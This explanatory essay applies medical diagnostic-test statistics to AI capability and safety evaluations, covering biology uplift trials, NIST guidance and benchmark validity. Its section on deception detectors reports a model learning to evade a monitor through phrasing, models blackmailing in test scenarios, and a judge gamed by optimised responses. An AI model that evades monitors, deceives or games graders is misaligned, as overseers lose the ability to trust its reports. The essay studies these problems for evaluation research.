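Graders can also agree with each other and be wrong, so the International Network wants evaluators to check them against human judgements. In another of Messing's experiments, nine people judged whether 50 model responses about political institutions favoured one country over another, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Automated graders matched the majority view between 66% and 84% of the time, depending on the set-up, and combining several set-ups gave 80%. Because people disagree, one expert would be a weak check on Test E's graders. The developer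 should also add extra borderline answers to the sample, since a random sample may contain very few.

Some grading errors come from the answer key. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports such errors in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service tasks. An agent that confidently solved a task could be marked wrong and therefore also look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better.

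### Can a score of 62 be told from one of 58?

Even with perfect grading, scores change from run to run. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and found that an agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. Average accuracy does not show this inconsistency. It is the same for an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks and one that fails a different 30% each time, but only the first has weaknesses that a developer can find and fix.

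To combine the sources of error, statisticians use the variance, which is the square of the SD, because the variances of independent errors add up. For Test E:

Variance of the score = Q/n + S/s + G/g + R/(n × s × r)

Q is the variance between questions, S between prompt and tool set-ups, G between graders, and R between repeated answers to the same question. The developer uses n questions, s set-ups and g graders, and runs each question r times with each set-up. Messing gives a fuller formula, with separate terms for combinations such as a particular grader on a particular question.

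Suppose a pilot study finds that Q = 450, S = 6, G = 4 and R = 300, where S is the variation between set-ups that competent teams have each tuned for themselves. If fresh questions show that one set-up is plainly better, the developer should use it rather than average it with the others. With 50 questions, one set-up, one grader and one run, the variance is 450/50 + 6 + 4 + 300/50 = 25. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the score, is the square root of 25, or 5 points.

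A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 62 it runs from about 52 to 72, and for a score of 58 from about 48 to 68. Test E in this form therefore cannot distinguish a model that scores 62 from one that scores 58. A model whose true average is 58 would reach the cut-off about one time in three.

Repeating the test is the obvious response, but it only reduces one of the four errors:

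| Design | Questions | Set-ups | Graders | Runs | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, one of everything else | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 25 | 5.0 |
| The same, with ten runs | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 19.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 questions, three set-ups, three graders, one run | 9 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 150 questions, three set-ups, three graders, one run | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 7 | 2.6 |

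Running the evaluation ten times lowers the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.4. Adding questions, set-ups and graders lowers it much more, and a small pilot can show which to add first. Messing estimates that a pilot with 30 questions, two prompts and three repeats, costing under a dollar, is enough to identify the largest source of error, though paying people to mark biology answers would cost far more.

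Even the best design in the table leaves a margin of error of about 5 points on either side, so scores between 55 and 65 remain doubtful. The developer could add the safeguards to every model that scores above 55 and accept more false positives.

Comparing two models is easier than comparing one model with a fixed cut-off. If both models answer the same questions and the same grader marks them, a generous grader raises both scores and the difference stays about the same. When the developer compares one model's score with a cut-off of 60, a generous grader raises the score but not the cut-off, so the error remains in the comparison.

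### Leaked questions

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web. If Test E's questions and answers got into that text, a model could reproduce the answers without being able to solve new problems. The score would rise for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, much as biotin can distort a blood test. Leaks can also happen during the test, when a model searches for the answers online or finds a solution file left in the testing environment.

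Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare the answers of two models. Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which training on data from the site improved performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%, without a matching gain on other benchmarks. The result shows how far a score can rise without a general improvement in ability, though exposure to similar questions is not quite the same as memorising leaked answers.

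The direct way to check for a leak is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose a model scores 64 on the old Test E and 56 on a new version with another 50 questions. With the variances above, and the same set-up and grader, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points between two sets of that size, so the 8-point fall could be due to chance. With 200 questions in each set, chance would explain only about 5 points, and the same fall would give the developer good reason to suspect a leak.

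Keeping the questions private reduces the risk. Medical researchers also keep developers away from validation data, so that nobody can train software to the test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that will grade models on exclusive data. It starts with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The hidden data resemble the unlabelled samples used in proficiency testing, but a proficiency scheme would test the evaluators rather than the models, by sending several teams the same model and the same set of answers and comparing their scores.

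### What NIST recommends

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the practices cover choosing a benchmark to suit a stated objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, look for bugs, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average.

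The draft's statistical advice deals mainly with variation from the model's changing answers and the choice of questions. The draft acknowledges that an analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and testing conditions. For Test E, counting only variation from answers and questions would give a standard error of 3.9 instead of 5. The draft treats the number of runs largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also recommend testing with reworded prompts and reporting the worst failures alongside the average.

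NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, followed in February. In it, Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that someone might have asked. The choice of questions adds no error to benchmark accuracy, which covers only those questions, so Test E's standard error would be 4 instead of 5. But novices will ask questions that are not on the test, so the developer needs generalized accuracy and its larger error. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

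Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and state its assumptions. They demonstrate one that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. The AI models answered individual questions more consistently in the penguin set, but the shared average did not show this difference. This kind of statistical model can give narrower intervals than simple averaging, but only if its extra assumptions hold.

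Both documents concern benchmarks. In November 2026 NIST also opened for comment a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence.

### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Even if the developer makes all these improvements, Test E's questions might cover only planning and written instructions, and not how to recognise by eye that a cell culture has gone bad. Running the test more times would not reveal this gap. Messing gives the example of a test for toxic language that omits coded hate speech. Such a test could give very precise results and still miss part of what it was meant to measure.

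Graders can introduce a similar error if they all reward the same irrelevant quality. They might give high marks to long, confident answers that a beginner could not follow. Adding more graders with the same preference would narrow the margin of error around a score that was still too high. AlpacaEval uses an automated judge to compare models' answers, and Zheng and colleagues (2025) achieved a win rate of 86.5% on it with responses optimised to exploit the judge.

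Automation makes this more likely, because it encourages evaluators to choose tasks that a machine can mark easily. The International Network therefore advises them to decide explicitly whether automated grading suits the ability they want to measure. For Test E, short factual questions would be easy to mark and would give very repeatable scores. Advice on rescuing a failed experiment would be harder to mark consistently, but it may be what a novice needs most.

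## Does the score track the real danger it is meant to indicate?

Even a precise score may have little to do with the danger. To check the score's predictive validity, researchers must compare it with a sound reference standard, as they would to check the clinical validity of a medical test. For AI, that standard would be an independent way of finding out which models are dangerous.

Medical researchers had a sound standard for testing software that looks for eye damage from diabetes, because the damage is visible in photographs of the retina and doctors have a clinical definition of when it is bad enough to refer the patient. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues compared software's classifications of such photographs with a standard based on ophthalmologists' readings and found high sensitivity and specificity. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in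 Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, praise the study for combining accurate results with a sound account of what the photographs and labels represent. They add that the study shows the software can detect the condition in photographs, but not whether it should guide treatment in a particular clinic.

### How a reference standard can mislead

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), a draft for companies that make tests, calls a standard "perfect" if doctors generally accept it and its risk of error is negligible. Many standards fall short of that, and researchers who use one will almost always get a sensitivity and specificity that are too high or too low, usually without being able to tell which.

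Suppose that 40 of 200 men have prostate cancer and that biopsy finds only 32 of the tumours. A flawless new blood test would flag all 40 men, but researchers who judged it against biopsy would count eight of them as false positives and report a specificity of 160/168, or 95%. A worse blood test that flagged only the 32 men whose tumours biopsy found would agree with biopsy on every man and look perfect, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

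Statisticians can correct for a standard's errors if they know how often they occur. But a common correction assumes that the test and the standard err independently, and FDA warns that this may not hold when both measure the same substance. Test E, the invented biology evaluation, would have this problem if the developer checked it against a panel of experts who read the same written answers. Both the graders and the panel could miss that a beginner couldn't follow the advice.

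Where no perfect standard exists, the guidance suggests that a panel build one from agreed criteria. If that is also impossible, researchers should report how often the test agrees with another test, as genetic laboratories do. They should not report this agreement as sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

A different error, incorporation bias, arises when the reference standard includes the result of the test being checked. If doctors diagnose an illness from symptoms, a scan and a new blood test, the blood test will match the diagnosis partly because it helped to produce it. AI developers could easily make this mistake. Anthropic, for example, combines several kinds of evidence into one judgement of a model's biological risk. If a developer included Test E in such a judgement and later checked Test E against it, the developer would be comparing the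 test partly with itself. People whose verdict on a model's danger will serve as the standard should therefore reach it without seeing the model's score.

Verification bias arises when researchers apply the standard mainly to people who test positive. Biopsies are unpleasant and carry some risk, so doctors seldom perform them on men with low PSA readings. In the earlier two-by-two table, 32 of the 40 cancers were among the 48 men with high readings.

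| Who has a biopsy | Cancers found | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 men | 40 | 32/40 = 80% |
| Only the 48 with high readings | 32 | 32/32 = 100% |
| The 48, plus a random quarter of the other 152 | 32 + 2 | 32/(32 + 4 × 2) = 80% |

In the last row, each cancer in the random quarter stands for four among all the men with low readings. The sample is small, so the estimate would vary a good deal by chance, but it would be right on average.

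FDA objects to a related shortcut, in which researchers compare a new test with an imperfect standard and use a better method to check only the cases where the two disagree. This assumes that both are right whenever they agree. Researchers also have to use the better method on a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

A developer has most reason to pay for an uplift study when a model's benchmark scores are high. If developers study only models that score above 60 on Test E, nobody learns how many of the other models are false negatives.

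### What could confirm a dangerous capability?

Real misuse would be the most direct evidence that a model is dangerous, but it is rare and hard to trace to a particular model, and it comes too late. The next best evidence is an uplift study. Two uplift studies of biology novices came out in February 2026, with very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems relevant to misuse. All the work was done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, using language models for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task under one condition.

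The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. (An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%.)

Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult models or colleagues. In the set where models did not help, the researchers had given both groups the scientific paper the problem was based on. They suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, models help on this task mainly by saving people from having to find the right source. The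 researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set, so its result is less reliable.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a model's own score overstated what people achieved with its help, even on tasks done entirely on a computer. On a molecular biology test, for instance, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Raman and colleagues described the same pattern in medical advice.

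The study is a weak reference standard for Test E, because its participants also produced answers rather than experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work. For eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, spent four hours a day in a laboratory working on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block risky requests. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using language models. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

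The team's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the group with models about 76% of the time.

So few people finished that the researchers afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

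### Two readings of the laboratory trial

The trial may show that benchmarks overstate practical help. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many people expected such scores to carry over to the laboratory. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

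Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

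Alternatively, the trial may have been too small to reveal a real effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

There are also signs of partial progress. Researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group succeeded. On one core task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, at 80% to 63%. That comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and because testing several tasks makes it more likely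 that at least one difference will appear significant by chance.

A modest benefit would explain nearly all of these results. The trial is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and a higher chance of detecting the 4.16-fold effect from the computer-based study. The benefit in practical work was therefore probably much smaller than the gain on written questions, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. A developer who had relied on a written test at the time would have overestimated how much its models helped novices in the lab.

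In November 2026, a second look at the trial's records changed the explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports the analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One core task required participants to choose materials and a method before doing any manual work. According to the trial's original records, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded at the task. This made it look as though most had failed for lack of manual skill.

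The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues accept that people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

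The reason novices fail matters for benchmark design. If they fail because they lack manual skill, no written test of the model will predict how they do. If they fail because the model picks the wrong materials, a written test can include that problem, using the sort of vague question a novice would ask. In that case, the trial is also a poor guide to current models.

### Evidence on newer models

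Models have improved fast enough that any such trial is soon out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news article on the report, describes stronger effects in biology than the trial found. Non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult procedure as those with only the internet. The Institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model. That success alone does not show uplift, though, because five people in the trial's internet group completed the core tasks without a model.

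Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of the company's new model, Beam. Novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a dangerous biological project, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. It also reports a small number of participants and a significant outlier, which make it hard to establish that an effect is absent. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

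Researchers have begun using the same design for other dangers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK institute in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

### Could a trial serve as Test E's reference standard?

A laboratory trial is probably the best standard available for Test E, but it is imperfect because the result depends on the participants' skill with language models as well as on the models. In Hong's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. Other people might get more help from the same models, particularly once somebody has built tools around them. If the trial understates the danger, researchers will count some of Test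 E's correct warnings as false positives.

The number of models is another difficulty. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial produced one result for all the models together, but a two-by-two table for Test E needs a separate verdict on each. Testing ten models against one control group, with 75 people in each group, would take 825 participants.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. Finding staff was harder than finding money, and the work took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. This plan would suit Test E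 well, but it assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which is not possible once anyone can download the model.

Even success in a laboratory is only an indirect measure of actual harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future trial would imply if it found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results, but they saw each other's forecasts at the same time, which could also have caused the convergence.

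### What could confirm that a model is deceptive?

For a tendency such as deception, it is not even clear what the trial would be. Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and labels each answer honest or deceptive. To calculate its sensitivity, they need a set of answers they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not have such a set. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

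Some behaviour misleads without being intended to. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then goes out to play, may be whining only because it has worked before. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is thinking about what the opponent will believe. AI systems can be as hard to classify as the dog. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of phrasing.

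Role-play causes a different problem, because many tests put the model in a fictional situation that encourages lying. In an example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a guard at a secret facility who must tell the President whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the guard's posture and steady voice as he assured the President that all was well. MASK's scoring rule would label this dishonest, but the model may have been speaking a character's false lines, as an actor does, without lying to the user.

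Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see prompts like these in real use. The larger and newer models mostly called them implausible. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so this does not prove that the models saw the scenarios as fiction while responding to them.

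A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may have been an honest mistake, but a researcher who knew only that the statement was false would have labelled it a lie.

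More transcripts of the same kind would not settle these disputes. Mukundan and colleagues, who write mainly about systems that judge people, give the general reason. Let *o* be everything that researchers can observe and *z* the hidden state, which in this case is whether the model meant to deceive:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The data determine how often each observation occurs, p(o), but not the probability of the hidden state given the observation, q(z | o), which depends on what one assumes the behaviour means. Suppose a model makes false statements in 30 of 100 conversations, and a detector flags exactly those 30. If all 30 were deception, the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. If all 30 were role-play, the same transcripts give a specificity of 70% and leave the sensitivity unknown.

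Researchers therefore need a different kind of evidence. In the dog's case, one could check whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers can similarly alter a scenario to change what a model should believe, then check whether its behaviour changes as a deceiver's would.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think each is useful but none is enough alone. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, regardless of its intentions. Examples of such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction. A falsehood detector could also miss deception that uses only true statements, such as a selectively critical summary of a loan application.

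Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning includes a plan to deceive. These cases are the clearest examples of deception available, and the researchers consider labels based on them sound for current models. But if every labelled example contains a written plan, a detector might learn to recognise the plan and miss deception that the model doesn't write down. This is close to incorporation bias, because the test and the reference standard would both depend on the same text.

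Researchers could also train a model to deceive, or give it a false belief by training it on invented documents. Such training may produce only a reflex, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Invented beliefs don't always take hold, so researchers again have to find out what the model believes. This is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Researchers could instead study systems that act, such as coding agents. A person's actions can expose a lie, and similarly, an agent that says one thing and does another is better evidence of lying than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations for what the agent did.

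The last option is to build a detector on simple examples and hope that it works on strategic deception, which it might. Smith and colleagues object only that nobody could show that it had worked, and a company would want that evidence before pausing a release because of the detector.

For now, evaluators can make more progress on tendencies defined by behaviour. Anthropic's test of whether a model falsely claims to have finished a task has a simple reference standard, because someone can check the work. A test like that could have good predictive validity for false reports in similar work, but it would not show whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

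### What agent-safety benchmarks track

Without a good reference standard, researchers can still check whether a score correlates with what it should and not with what it shouldn't. Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for four benchmarks of AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is safe. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it is working with.

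R-Judge's main score turned out to have a serious flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and scored only 0.702. F1 does not directly count safe records that are correctly cleared. It also depends on the mix of cases. If only 20% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.33. The balanced accuracy of that strategy, which is the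 average of its sensitivity and specificity, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Wang and colleagues then measured how closely safety scores follow general ability, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They used rank correlation, which is +1 when two scores put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

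| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Specificity (share of safe records cleared) | +0.16 | +0.07 |

F1 scores on R-Judge seem to largely reflect a model's general ability, but specificity scores hardly do. Some link with ability is reasonable, since recognising danger in a long record takes skill. It is a problem, though, when a developer reports a higher F1 as progress in safety and the model has only become more capable.

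More capable models did not consistently behave more safely either. Among the original models, those that knew more were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). When the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16.

The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence. The same model ranked last on R-Judge's specificity because it called nearly every record unsafe. The benchmarks measure different things, so their disagreement does not make any of them invalid, but a developer might choose a different model depending on which score they used.

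The strongest link was between AgentHarm, which measures compliance with harmful requests, and a separate test of whether models comply with such requests when users try to trick them. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.72, with an interval of +0.17 to +0.97. This agreement suggests that AgentHarm captures a model's tendency to comply, but neither test estimates how much harm a model does after release.

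The audit also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge's specificity with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02). When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. If the developer of Test E could afford uplift studies on only seven models, a correlation of that size between scores and real help could easily be due to chance.

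## Why can a test that separates extreme cases fail on borderline ones?

A test's measured accuracy depends on which cases researchers check, even when the reference standard is good. If they compare very ill people with perfectly healthy ones, almost any test will look accurate. Doctors learned how misleading that comparison can be from a blood test for bowel cancer.

### The carcinoembryonic antigen test

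In 1965, researchers in Montreal described a substance they had found in bowel tumours and in the gut of the early fetus, but not in normal adult bowel. They named it carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA. A method of measuring it in blood followed in 1969. The Montreal group detected CEA in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and in no healthy people. Gold, one of the discoverers, and Goldenberg recall in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* that these early results came from patients with established cancer. Despite warnings, word spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand".

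Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic tried the test on a wider range of patients. In 1972 LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, reported that the original method had detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. An improved version detected 82%, but it also gave positive results for most patients whose bowels were inflamed and showed no sign of cancer. Its specificity therefore depended heavily on the comparison group:

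| People without cancer | Positive results | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 2 of 14 | 86% |
| Patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis | 28 of 38 | 26% |

Doctors can usually tell a cancer patient from a healthy person without help, but they do need help with patients who have bowel symptoms. The test did badly on those patients, and how badly depended on how ill they were. Another team, led by Moore, got a positive result from only one of 41 colitis patients, and surgeons found a cancer in that one. LeBel and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Moore's because their patients were ill enough to need surgery, while most of Moore's were outpatients.

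The test also missed early cancers. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence, cites a study of 358 colon cancer patients who came for surgery. CEA was high in 4% of patients at stage I, 25% at stage II, 44% at stage III and 65% at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. Screening is meant to find cancers early, so the review calls the test unsuitable for it. The review does recommend using CEA to watch for the cancer's return after surgery.

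The choice of patients is only part of the explanation. The Cleveland doctors could use only 60% of their first samples because of technical problems, and they suspected that the test was also detecting substances related to CEA. Unlike Moore's team, they found no link between the CEA level and the stage of the cancer.

### What went wrong

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. CEA was one of their two main examples. They blamed the failures partly on researchers not keeping the test result and the final diagnosis independent, and partly on researchers studying too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. The second error is now called spectrum bias.

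A little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a test catches 98% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones:

- If 90% of the cases are severe, sensitivity = 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94%
- If 20% of the cases are severe, sensitivity = 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

A hospital that treats advanced disease could accurately report that a test detects 94% of cases, but a family doctor who relied on that figure would miss almost a third of cases.

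Mild cases are harder to detect because most diseases have no clear boundary between sick and healthy. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of diabetes, for which the cut-off is a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 millimoles per litre. Because every measurement has some error, a person whose true level is 7.1 will often get a reading below 7, while a person at 12 hardly ever will. The number of wrong results therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off.

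Researchers simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, people's true levels formed a single bell-shaped curve, with many people near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. A study can create the second kind of population by accident if it recruits patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from the community.

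### How much does the choice of cases matter?

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. The main alternative is consecutive sampling, in which they enrol every eligible patient who arrives during a set period and only then find out who has the disease. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that case-control studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". Including only the sickest patients inflates sensitivity, and including only the healthiest controls inflates specificity.

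Consecutive sampling also stops researchers from leaving out difficult cases. When one team enrolled consecutive patients to test how well emergency doctors could find blood clots in the leg with ultrasound, sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%. Other teams that did not use consecutive sampling had reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those teams may have excluded complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan, or ambiguous results.

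To compare many studies at once, statisticians combine sensitivity and specificity into a diagnostic odds ratio:

Diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

The diagnostic odds ratio for the PSA table at the start is (32 × 144) / (16 × 8) = 36. A useless test has a ratio of 1. Dividing the ratio found with a suspect study design by the ratio found with a sound one gives a relative diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how much the suspect design exaggerates the test's accuracy.

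In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs roughly tripled the apparent performance of a test. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did a similar review of 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses, each covering one test. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 37.3). The table shows what those numbers would mean for a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, if the exaggeration affected both equally.

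| Relative diagnostic odds ratio | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|
| 1 (no exaggeration) | 80% |
| 3 (Lijmer's estimate) | 87% |
| 4.9 (Rutjes's estimate) | 90% |
| 0.6 (bottom of Rutjes's interval) | 76% |
| 37.3 (top of Rutjes's interval) | 96% |

The interval is so wide that it includes no exaggeration, and even a slight understatement. Only five of the 487 studies used this design, and they covered two tests. The exaggeration was severe for one test, a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, and much smaller for the other, a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Rutjes and colleagues also used a statistical method that lets the effect differ between tests, which widens the interval. The 4.9 is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect. Lijmer's result and the simple reason for expecting spectrum bias are better grounds for taking it seriously.

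In the same analysis, case-control studies that avoided the extremes had a ratio of only 1.1. This suggests that extreme cases bias results more than separate recruitment does, though the interval is again wide. Studies with non-consecutive samples had a ratio of 1.5, and studies of patients whom doctors had already referred for the test had a ratio of 0.5. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that people who obviously have or don't have a disease may never reach the test, which leaves the harder cases.

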